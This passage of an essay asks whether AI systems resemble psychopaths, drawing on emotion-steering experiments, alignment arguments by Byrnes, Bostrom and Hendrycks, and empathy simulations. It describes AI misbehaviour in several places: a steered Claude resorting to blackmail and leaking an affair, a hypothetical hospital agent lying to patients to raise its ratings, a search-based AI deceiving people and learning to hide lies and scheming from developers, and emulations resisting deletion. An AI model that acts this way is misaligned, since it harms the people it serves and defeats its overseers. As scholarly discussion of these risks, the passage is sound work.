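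An experiment with seven open models partly answers these objections. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had each model write passages about two meaningless "zones". They ran the same text through the model again, adding a hidden positive or negative pattern only during the passages about one zone. Then they switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. In five of the seven models, the pattern reliably shifted the choice, although the visible text was identical. So a state can affect a later decision without showing up in the text. But the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, which suggests that the model had registered something about the zone and not about its own time there.

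The finding that most resembles a lack of affective empathy comes from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which extracted a pattern for pain from 25 open models. The pattern rose when a user insulted or gaslit the model. It fell below its level in neutral conversation when a user described their own suffering, and it was lowest when the user had a migraine or a broken arm. If affective empathy means that another person's pain registers as one's own, these models seem not to have it.

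The patterns for fear and negative emotion, however, responded more to the user's suffering than to harm aimed at the model. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) retested the pain pattern on three models and found that at some early and middle stages of processing it responded most to insults and threats aimed at the model, while at late stages it responded more to the same words aimed at other people. In Claude, the pattern for "loving" grew stronger as the model prepared to answer, whatever the user's mood. Models evidently detect other people's distress, but these results don't show that they feel it too.

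AI systems also have a good deal of moral knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral concepts occupy separate directions inside models, and that intervening on these directions changes the models' moral judgements. Novelli once proposed competent moral talk as evidence of feeling, because psychopaths use moral words oddly. For example, one woman with a long record of fraud assured a parole board that her word was as good as gold. Novelli tried this test on an early Google chat program, which answered "the fact that you have a child" when asked what is immoral. Current chatbots pass easily, but this is probably better evidence that moral vocabulary can be learned from text than that chatbots feel anything. It puts them in the position of Levy's anthropologist, who can learn a community's morals without sharing them.

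The restraint premise depends on whether anything in the system restrains it as guilt and compassion restrain people, more than on what that thing is called. "Emotionless" is a poor description of a model whose behaviour changes so much with patterns learned from human emotion. But those patterns don't reliably favour restraint, and someone who can strengthen the "calm" pattern can also weaken it.

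### The checklist applied to machines

Robert Hare designed his checklist to assess people, and some of its items concern their childhoods, marriages and criminal records. The table lists seven traits from the checklist and shows whether a language model appears to have each one, could have it, or has no counterpart to it.

| Trait | In a language model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charm | Appears to have it | Chatbots are often warm and flattering. More "loving" made Claude more flattering still. |
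| Lying | Appears to have it | An earlier Claude model said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A false statement is only a lie if there is an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish here. |
| Lack of remorse | Appears to have it | No AI is known to feel remorse. Claude has a pattern for "remorseful", but it is unclear whether this ever holds it back. |
| Grandiosity | Could have it | With "nervous" suppressed, Claude boasted of beating its replacement. Normally, when a user called it perfect, it said that the praise made it uncomfortable. |
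| Boredom | No clear counterpart | Models show an aversion to tedious tasks, but there is no sign that they go looking for excitement. |
| Impulsivity | Could have it | Under strong "angry" steering, Claude gave away a secret that it could have used as leverage. |
| Parasitic living | No counterpart | An AI runs on other people's electricity, but it has no living to earn and its owner keeps the profits. |

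AI systems most easily share the psychopathic traits that show up in conversation, and mostly lack those that depend on having needs or a life to manage. Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots pleasant, and nobody has shown that charm and callousness go together in AI, so a chatbot's charm isn't evidence that it is callous.

### Four reasons to deceive a patient

Even an AI system with every trait in the table might not aim to hurt anyone. The word "psychopath" covers several motives, which an example can help separate. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to explain test results to patients, and judges the agent only by their satisfaction scores. A woman asks about her scan, which shows a shadow that needs a biopsy. The agent tells her that everything is fine, and she gives it the highest score.

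- Indifference means that her health counts for nothing either way. The agent lies because good news gets better ratings, and the untreated tumour is a side effect.
- Instrumental cruelty means hurting her because the hurt is useful. Perhaps patients give the highest ratings just after a bad scare. The agent tells her on Friday that she is dying, lets her spend the weekend believing it, and apologises for the mix-up on Monday.
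- Malice means that harming her is the goal. The agent hides the shadow even though the truth would have earned five stars, perhaps because she once complained about it.
- Sadism means enjoying her suffering. Any patient would do, and one who died without ever being frightened would be a disappointment.

Changing how the agent is scored would distinguish most of these cases. Suppose the hospital began to reward the agent for getting patients treated in time. An indifferent agent would book the biopsy, and an instrumentally cruel one would stop frightening people on Fridays. A malicious or sadistic agent would accept a lower score to keep causing harm.

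Nerantzi says that AI and psychopaths both lack moral emotions and are skilled at reaching goals. These two traits are enough to produce indifference to suffering. Indifference becomes instrumental cruelty when suffering helps achieve a goal, which in this case depends on how the hospital measures success. Malice requires a goal of causing harm, which neither trait supplies. Sadism requires enjoyment, so if AI feels nothing, the same lack of feeling that makes it resemble a psychopath also prevents it from being a sadistic one, the most frightening kind.

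Today's models may not even be indifferent to harm. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate a score for each activity. Helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583, compared with 1,374 for putting data into tables and 2,465 for being trusted with something important. These are only stated preferences, and Anthropic trains Claude to be harmless, but an indifferent model would not score fraud so far below putting data into tables.

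The lie to the patient could also come from something like kindness. In another of the team's tests, a user believes that his paintings predict disasters. Claude normally suggests, politely, that he is remembering the paintings that matched a disaster and forgetting the ones that didn't. When the team turned up "loving", it told him he had "a profound gift". Some human doctors hide bad news for much the same reason, and people don't generally call them psychopaths.

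The model showed something closer to malice when the researchers turned up "angry" in the blackmail scenario. A small increase produced more blackmail, but a large one produced less, because the model told the whole company about the affair instead. "Let him BURN," it wrote. Blackmail works only while the secret is kept, so this was revenge that defeated the model's own aim. Because the researchers had added the anger, the result is not evidence that models become vengeful by themselves.

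### A human with a part missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, but they distrust any argument that gives a machine human motives, so they are unlikely to favor the comparison with psychopaths. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of such an argument, in which an AI turns on people because it resents working without pay. They argue that a mind can be highly intelligent without the brain circuitry that makes people vengeful or gives them a sense of fairness.

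Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite mistake mechanomorphism: imagining an AI that blindly carries out its instructions until everyone is dead, never realising that people wanted something else. A capable AI would know exactly what people wanted. The hospital's agent, for example, would understand that the woman wanted the truth about her scan. They worry about an AI that knows what people want but doesn't care, and that harms them as a side effect of its plans or as a step towards its goal.

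The history of computer chess shows the problem with imagining a machine as a person with something removed. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, called it ridiculous that a computer might ever beat him, because machines had no intuition or imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the next year it won their match. Deep Blue had no imagination or desire to win, but by searching through an enormous number of positions it found moves that people had needed imagination to find.

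A lack of emotion also affects people and machines differently. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a patient of Antonio Damasio's who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He could hardly choose a doctor's appointment and took irrational risks, because his brain relied on emotion to make decisions. Deep Blue, which was designed to work without emotion, made excellent decisions. So there is no reason to expect an AI without guilt to behave like a person without guilt, who still has a human brain in other respects and probably wants money, status and a good time.

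But the warning against anthropomorphism is harder to apply to language models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody should assume an AI has human-like emotions without a further argument, and Sofroniew and colleagues offer one. A model that has learned to predict how people behave in text has learned what resentful people do, and it may act resentfully when its situation resembles theirs, even without any of the circuitry behind human resentment.

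The comparison may be unfair to psychopaths in one respect. The Next Web, which called all AI agents psychopaths, also said that being one doesn't make a person bad. A conscious adult who learns that he has little feeling for others can do something about it. He can follow rules even if he doesn't feel their force, ask his wife what would upset her, and avoid jobs caring for vulnerable people. Nerantzi's AI agent can't reconsider its goals in this way. On this view, its behaviour might be harder to predict than a psychopath's, since we know roughly what humans want.

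The reply probably overstates the importance of consciousness. A system that could describe its own tendencies accurately, and whose goals included behaving well, might compensate for a deficit without feeling anything. But it would have to detect the deficit first, and Ferrara's experiments suggest it may not. Ferrara added the pain pattern to an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and had it choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in at least 80 percent of trials. When Ferrara gave the model ordinary tasks under the same pattern and then asked what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials.

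A simple classifier could still read the state from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, and a little extra training taught the model to report it every time. Nobody can do either of these things with a psychopath, or put him through the same situation a thousand times to see how he behaves. In that sense, an AI may be more predictable than a psychopath, provided its developers examine its internal activity and don't just ask it how it feels.

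## Whether a copy of human intelligence would keep human restraint

People feel compassion and guilt because of evolution, which machines did not go through. Some people conclude from this that a machine with human intelligence would have no compassion. Whether they are right depends on what the machine's builders copy: a particular person's brain, the way brains learn, or human writing.

### Copying a kind person

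Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a kind school nurse and runs the emulation on a computer. A crying child would upset the emulation as much as it upset the nurse, and if the emulation turned out ruthless, something other than the copying must have caused it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this predictability through inheritance. A mind made from a human template might have that human's motives, and might keep some of them even after it became far more intelligent.

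A copying error might remove human restraint from a copy of human intelligence. Bostrom warns that the uploading process could easily corrupt the emulation's values, and so could running or enhancing it later. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, an online reading group discussion, notes that brain injuries can dramatically change a person's character. But the psychopath scenario requires a machine that has lost its conscience and kept its social skill, and most faults would probably do more general damage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most experimental changes to an emulation's software to leave it impaired or mentally ill.

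Deliberate changes are more worrying because the owner can discard the failures. Shulman describes making thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, trying different training or software changes on them, using the most productive copies as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Cheap copying also pushes wages down until an emulation earns just enough to rent the computer it runs on. Suppose the nurse's copies collect debts, and reluctance to frighten people costs a copy five percent of what it brings in. At subsistence wages, that copy can't pay its rent, but one edited to be less squeamish can, so this process could produce a psychopath even if nobody wanted one.

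Shulman expects selection to work against selfish emulations. The cheapest way to use emulations would be to save one at its freshest, run a copy for an hour's work, delete it and start another. A copy that cared about its own survival would rather escape, so the market would favour copies willing to die for the group. Shulman calls such groups superorganisms. Their members wouldn't live off other people as a psychopath does, but they could be terrifying to outsiders. He imagines a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who cared about themselves would see a nine-in-ten chance of death, but a superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day and would replace these too. Its members' loyalty to one another could make it ruthless to everyone else.

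An owner could also use these methods to protect the nurse's conscience, by testing copies in staged situations and restoring the saved version before experience changed a copy's values. Shulman recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, describes emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI.

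In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) focus on dangers that don't come from the emulation's character. They think emulation would be safer if it came early, while slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also expect a lot to depend on computer security, because emulations would be more destabilising if computing time were easy to steal. A thief could then run many copies of an emulated nurse and edit any that objected.

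Even an unedited emulation might behave worse once it had enormous power. Byrnes lists this among the risks of emulation in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). He is unsure how far power corrupts people, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and arguably stayed sane and humble. Rulers are a biased sample, since most sought power and the nurse did not. But history has no close parallel to her position, because no ruler has been able to run a million copies of himself.

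### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

The brain-like learning machine in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* does not inherit a human conscience. Byrnes agrees with his critics that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect, since almost nothing in the world is a ruthless sociopath, but he argues for expecting it anyway.

1. Some future AI will be able to do very impressive things on its own, such as founding and running innovative companies for years, or inventing new sciences.
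2. An AI that chose its actions at random would practically never manage this, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the actions that work.
3. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that serve its goals, or it imitates skilled humans.
4. A search will use any means that works, unless its designers find a way to prevent this, and nobody yet knows how.
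5. An AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But imitation can't take it far beyond what people have already done.
6. A superintelligence must therefore get its power from search, and it will be ruthless by default.

"By default" means that the conclusion holds unless somebody invents a technique that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes is looking for one himself.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which he illustrates with the goal of making a human happy. An example with invented numbers shows how this harmless goal goes wrong. The system rates each plan by the probability that a certain man will be happy. Cooking him a good dinner gets 60 percent. Finding him some friends gets only 75, because he may quarrel with them, while keeping him permanently drugged gets 99. A person who thought of the third plan would be horrified and drop it, but the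 system's calculation doesn't include horror and treats the man's objections as an obstacle. If he would fight off an injection, hiding the drug in his dinner scores higher than telling him about it, so the system would deceive him even though nobody had rewarded it for deception.

Adding a rule against lying may not help. The programmers can punish only the lies they notice, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers".

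Byrnes's evidence is the experience of people who built such systems in the 2010s and earlier. He says they will confirm that these algorithms were ruthless whenever they worked at all, unless the programmers went out of their way to prevent it. He doesn't mind this in a program that plays chess or designs chips. Their experience is good evidence that a search algorithm will exploit flaws in how it is scored, but weaker evidence about a system that understands people, since those programs had no model of what their programmers wanted.

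### Understanding and caring

Long before Byrnes wrote, Loosemore (2014) objected in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that a superintelligence would surely know better than to drug people. His title refers to an AI that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip. He also criticises the "Gobbling Psychopath AI", his name for Stephen Omohundro's 2008 prediction that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably behave "like human sociopaths" in their pursuit of resources.

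Loosemore thinks these stories contradict themselves. A machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers tell it that the drip is an obvious case of such an error, the story can continue only if the machine answers "I don't care". To Loosemore, that means it treats its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. He expects any machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

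The standard reply is that the machine has made no error, because its goal was to maximise pleasure and the drip does that. Like the hospital's AI agent, it can know what people wanted and still not care. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general form of this reply. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have a great deal of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, says that critics picture a benevolent ghost in the machine that reads its own code and corrects it. But if the code contains no wish to do what the programmers meant, nothing else in the machine will supply one.

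This answers the charge of contradiction. A machine could coherently reply "I don't care" and still accept correction about the dose. But the thesis is only that an uncaring machine is possible, and Byrnes needs his fourth step to argue that one is likely.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they were satisfied. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. It would do so if it treated their approval as one more outcome to maximise, but not if "ask first" were a firm rule about what to do now, whatever the results. People follow rules like that all the time, but building them into a machine that is otherwise very good at getting results is difficult.

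He was also right that the design of the machine matters. He contrasted logical AI, which reasons from explicit goal statements, with networks in which many weak constraints interact and context affects everything. He knew of no logical AI with human-level abilities, but he counted about seven billion people as networks of the second kind. Today's language models are much closer to those networks than to logical AI. But people also have social instincts, so they can't show that the design alone is enough to make a mind decent.

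### What imitation might preserve

Several readers of Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that people also pursue goals by planning and learning from results, and have built a civilisation this way, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees and credits the social instincts that evolution gave people. He takes the human example as a sign that a way to build a capable and decent machine probably exists, but he is not certain because human decency might depend on growing up in a human body, among other humans and at human speed.

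One reader doubted that people are that decent and cited a long list of historical cruelties. Byrnes answered with a story about Alice, a retired hospice nurse alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard. Alice could torture her daughter out of curiosity, go off to do the dishes, or comfort her, and nobody would ever know which she did. Byrnes predicted that more than 90 percent of people in Alice's place would comfort her. The reader accepted that parents have such instincts but pointed out that many people decline to look after their own parents. Both could be right, since human restraint can be real and still cover few people. In that case, even a faithful copy of it might not protect a stranger.

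A more technical objection is that language models already combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They might learn human-like goals from human text and then keep those goals as further training makes them more capable. One reader thought this was more likely than not, if developers kept training the models to have a good character.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left for thousands of years in a sealed box containing a virtual world. Humans invented language, science and industry in a similar situation, with no one to teach them. Byrnes doubts that language models could do the same. If they could, they would have to keep changing their weights to absorb what they discovered, and they would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would pile up, so they would have to select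 ideas by whether they worked. Centuries of training on results would then dilute whatever the models had learned from people, including their decency.

The reader was not persuaded that training in the box would consist entirely of results, since it could also include training in good character. People also interpret new experience in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes asked exactly how this would work in a language model, and the reader admitted to still thinking it through. Byrnes has shown that decency could be lost, and the reader has described a way to keep reinforcing it, but nobody has tried this over a comparable period.

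His low opinion of language models dates from February 2026 and is the part of the argument most likely to become outdated. A model that proves a new theorem has, in a plain sense, gone beyond its training text. But his test is harder, because the models in the box would have to invent field after field with no human help.

The sealed box also has little to do with the debt collector, which needs the social skill of a talented person but no new sciences. A language model could get that skill by imitation, and Byrnes's fifth step predicts that such a machine won't be ruthless by default. So his argument supports the psychopath scenario for a future superintelligence and counts against it for an AI whose abilities come mostly from copying people. The debt collector falls between the two if its owner takes a language model and trains it heavily to recover more money.

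Another reader asked why there should be only two ways to do impressive things. Byrnes answered that if a third approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is reasonable but limited, because it relies on his not having heard of such an approach.

The same reader suggested copying the pressure that made people decent. Our ancestors needed allies, and allies watched each other closely. Someone who only pretended to care would have had to keep up a false story for years, so it may have been easier to actually care. Developers could put AIs under similar pressure, with other AIs as the judges. Byrnes doesn't think a false story is hard to keep up, since people can talk about a television character and the actor who plays him without confusing the two. He thinks lying is emotionally tiring for most people, but wouldn't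 be for a sociopath. A very intelligent AI could work out what its judges were looking for. And if developers looked inside the AI for signs of scheming and trained those signs away, they might only teach it to hide them.

This disagreement is about how well judges can detect dishonesty. Developers can inspect an AI far more closely than friends can inspect each other. If detection keeps pace with ability, honesty may well be easier for an AI than deception, as it perhaps was for our ancestors. Byrnes said he would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random weights with no human text, and the result was not psychopathic.

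### Building the social instincts in

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that someone has already built a ruthless brain-like AI and asks him how to fix it. Such a machine would have a reward function, code that determines what counts as rewarding, and inborn drives do the same job in people. He therefore tries to work out which human drives produce decent behaviour, and whether programmers could write something similar.

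Most of the good effects come from two of these drives, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. Both have a nasty counterpart for enemies, which makes it enjoyable when they suffer and rewarding to make them angry. Byrnes would leave out these counterparts by permanently fixing the machine's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The machine could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that a machine with no spite might be worse at simulating what spiteful people feel, and might need a small dose, perhaps only during training.

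Sympathy alone might not be enough to restrain a powerful machine. A machine that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering could strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. This is like the case of the drugged man on a larger scale, except that the machine now cares how people feel. Respect for what a sad friend wants stops a kind person from drugging them, and Byrnes traces that respect to Approval Reward, by way of pride, self-image and the habit of following social norms. If he is right, the usual statement of the restraint premise is incomplete, because a very compassionate machine could still be dangerous.

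A sufficiently powerful machine that wanted approval could manipulate people to get it. A machine that wanted people to approve of its answers would flatter them. One that wanted their lasting admiration might brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. In the psychopath scenario, manipulation results from a lack of social instincts, but the wish for approval is itself a social instinct.

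Byrnes also considers whether people are decent only because they might get caught, and argues both sides. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. If that fear is all that keeps people honest, nothing would restrain a superintelligence that could think of lies nobody would ever discover. But he also dreads discovery when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he's sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his image of himself as honest. People can also behave well for the sake of Jesus or a cartoon character they admire, and no amount of power would let someone manipulate a cartoon character into approving of bad behavior. He concludes that such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. His evidence is mostly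 his own introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most people.

Byrnes illustrates two kinds of pride with two wine lovers. One takes up wine because people he admires drink it, and the other loves the taste and comes to admire people who share his passion. Byrnes thinks the second kind of pride is more promising for machines. An AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they didn't want to hear it. He calls such an AI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Building one is his favourite plan, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

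How to balance the drives is also unsolved. If sympathy is set too high, the heroin problem returns, and if it is set too low, it has no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between must work, but he doesn't know where it is. Programmers would also have to decide whom the machine should care about. It might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or it might spend a fortune on the welfare of teddy bears.

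### What else evolution put in

Bloodlust and status-seeking, which are on Byrnes's list of human traits to leave out of a machine, also evolved. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that an AI has no survival instinct, because it never had to survive natural selection, and will pursue whatever goals people set for it. They think people fear an AI takeover because our ancestors were often violent primates among whom intelligence helped to win dominance. In their view, intelligence is a tool, like horns or sharp claws, and doesn't create the wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

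A machine probably wouldn't want power for its own sake unless something put that wish there, but it might seek power as a means to something else. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep existing, since it can do more for the goal if it is still around. He compares this to filling in a tax return, which most people do because of the consequences of not doing it, not out of instinct.

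Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disputes the claim that AIs escape natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a short version of his argument, which starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, developers build new ones from old ones, and the successful ones get copied. Selection often favours selfish animals, and Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour selfish AIs.

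"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors counts as selfish if those successors are also harder for humans to understand, because that reduces human control, whether or not the AI intends this. So even if Hendrycks is right about selection, selfishness in this sense doesn't by itself show that an AI would scheme.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. For generations people have killed dogs that attacked humans, or stopped them from breeding, so aggression was a disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. In their view, he shows that AIs undergo selection in the minimal sense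 that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection in the wild.

On their account, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI is domesticated by this test, because people decide which models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. People can be expected to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

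Hendrycks could object that competition will force developers to be less choosy. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and a lapse can be expensive for an airline. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works. But breeders developed plants and animals for centuries without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

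The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when applied to the debt collector, because its customers are lenders rather than the people it might harm, while an airline's customers are the people who die in its crashes. If a collector that bullies people recovers more money, lenders will buy it, and its developers will base the next version on it. This is domestication in the full sense, since humans control every step, but the debtor who suffers has no say in it. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred vicious dogs on purpose and an army could select AIs for being lethal.

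In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin writes that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". Similarly, developers who keep the models that seem honest may be selecting for the appearance of honesty. An AI that understood the process could hide its selfishness to get through. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument needs selection to create the trait. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, who argues that a reason to hide can come from any goal that training happens to produce, such as keeping the man happy. Boudry and Friederich set this kind of argument aside as a separate question.

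Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs went feral like escaped farm animals, copying themselves without human control and competing for money and computing time, blind selection could make them as selfish as he fears. But Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent machines would plan their own development rather than leave it to chance.

The absence of evolved drives would therefore both support and weaken the psychopath scenario. A machine without them would lack compassion and guilt, but also spite, greed and the urge to dominate. A human psychopath still has human appetites, which give him reasons to exploit people. A machine without those appetites would be very capable but have no motive to act. Anyone who predicts that it will cause harm has to explain what gave it a harmful goal or a goal that harm would serve.

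The possible answers differ a good deal in how much they assume. The one that assumes the least is that a person supplies the goal, as the lender does, and a search finds harmful means to it. Selection by customers who profit from the harm also needs only ordinary commercial motives, whereas feral competition requires that people first lose control of copying. A language model could also get harmful goals from its training text, which was written by people who did evolve and is full of revenge and greed as well as kindness. The model is therefore not free of evolution's influence, and its behavior depends partly on which of these human traits its later training brings out.

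## Whether feeling, a vulnerable body and fear of death restrain harm

The human debt collector gets tired, feels sick about the widow and worries about prison. Social instincts are only part of what holds him back. He can also be hurt and will die, and some researchers think this vulnerability is why people care about one another. If they are right, engineers might be able to make a machine care by making it vulnerable too.

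### Something to lose

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes building robots with self-preservation as the goal behind all their other goals. They would be made of soft materials full of sensors, in which a cut to the skin could threaten the parts underneath. The proposal is based on homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its temperature, chemistry and other conditions within the limits that life requires. Man and Damasio think the mind learns through feelings how well this process is going, so a robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired has no use for feelings. The robot they propose would have to find out for itself what was good and bad for it, and might come to care about what it did.

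This gives a robot a reason to look after itself, but not anyone else. Man and Damasio accept that more is needed. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They expect ethical behaviour only if there is "an obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others. Human psychopaths show why the second rule matters, because they have vulnerable bodies and will die like everyone else, but have little empathy for the people they harm.

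Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and others took up the second rule in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing sympathy, which could produce sociopathic machines. They also argued that an empathic machine should itself be vulnerable. In Crable's article, Damasio says he wants such a machine to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

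In *The human biological advantage over AI*, William Stewart argues that people know murder is wrong because they have suffered themselves. He doubts that engineers could ever build a machine that can suffer, because suffering requires a central nervous system, which has to be grown. He says a machine might behave lovingly because it had calculated that this worked, but it could stop "in a single processing cycle" if the calculation changed. Stewart concedes that people under stress tend to put themselves first and are kindest when they feel safe. This is a problem for the view that vulnerability produces care, because a threat to the body seems to be one of the things that make people selfish.

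Experiments can partly answer whether someone must have suffered in order to care. Stewart cites research that links low sensitivity to pain with psychopathic callousness. But *Walking a fine line* describes brain scans by Danziger and colleagues of people born unable to feel pain. When they saw others in pain, they showed activity in two of the regions that responded in the comparison group. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, they also used other frontal regions, so they may have worked out the other person's pain by reasoning. That study's title also indicates that dulling people's own pain by hypnosis weakens their brain's response to other people's. Personal experience of pain therefore probably helps without being strictly necessary. People born without pain presumably still know fear and grief, so they can't show whether a being that had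 never felt anything could care.

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Futurism that consciousness is part of what evolution gave people to make them empathetic, and that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". On his theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and this model produces the experience of being conscious. PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he thinks language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system (the nerves that control functions such as heartbeat and sweating). He would make AI cooperative by giving it better models of itself and of other minds, and he thinks conscious AI would probably be safer than unconscious AI.

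Psychopaths are conscious, so consciousness can't be enough to make a mind care. It might still be necessary, and Graziano's remark about sociopaths requires only that. But a manipulator, too, needs the ability to model other minds. Graziano proposes testing machines for consciousness by checking whether they can tell a human from another computer. A program written to defraud people would benefit from this ability because it could avoid targeting other programs.

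### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used simulations to test what makes a vulnerable agent help another. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the possessor, has all the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to Low at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

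Yoshida and Man trained the possessor by reinforcement learning under four conditions:

- No empathy: it senses only its own energy, and only its own energy matters to its reward.
- Cognitive empathy: it can also see its partner's energy, but its reward is the same as before.
- Affective empathy: it can't see its partner's energy, but its partner's need counts as part of its own.
- Full empathy: it can see its partner's energy, and its partner's need counts as part of its own.

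The reward depends on a number called the drive, D, which is larger when an agent's condition is worse. The agent earns reward by reducing it:

reward = β × (D before the action − D after it)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale, and the example below takes it as 1. In this simulation D is −ln P\*, where P\* measures how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set P\* at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so D is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one. Under the two conditions with coupling, the possessor's drive becomes

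D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the possessor is fed and its partner is hungry. If only the possessor's own drive, D, counts, then D starts at 0.05. Eating keeps it there, so the reward is zero. Passing the food leaves the possessor with a 10 percent chance of going hungry, which raises its expected drive to 0.35 and makes the expected reward −0.29. The possessor therefore does better by eating, even though it isn't hungry. These numbers are the same whether or not it can see its partner's energy.

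With coupling, D starts at 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00, or 1.55. Eating leaves it at 1.55 and again earns no reward. Passing the food almost eliminates the partner's share of the drive and lowers the expected total to 0.37. The possessor therefore does better to share, for a reward of about 1.18.

| Possessor fed, partner hungry | D before | Expected D after eating | Expected D after passing | Better choice |
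|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own drive only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Eat |
| Coupled drive | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |

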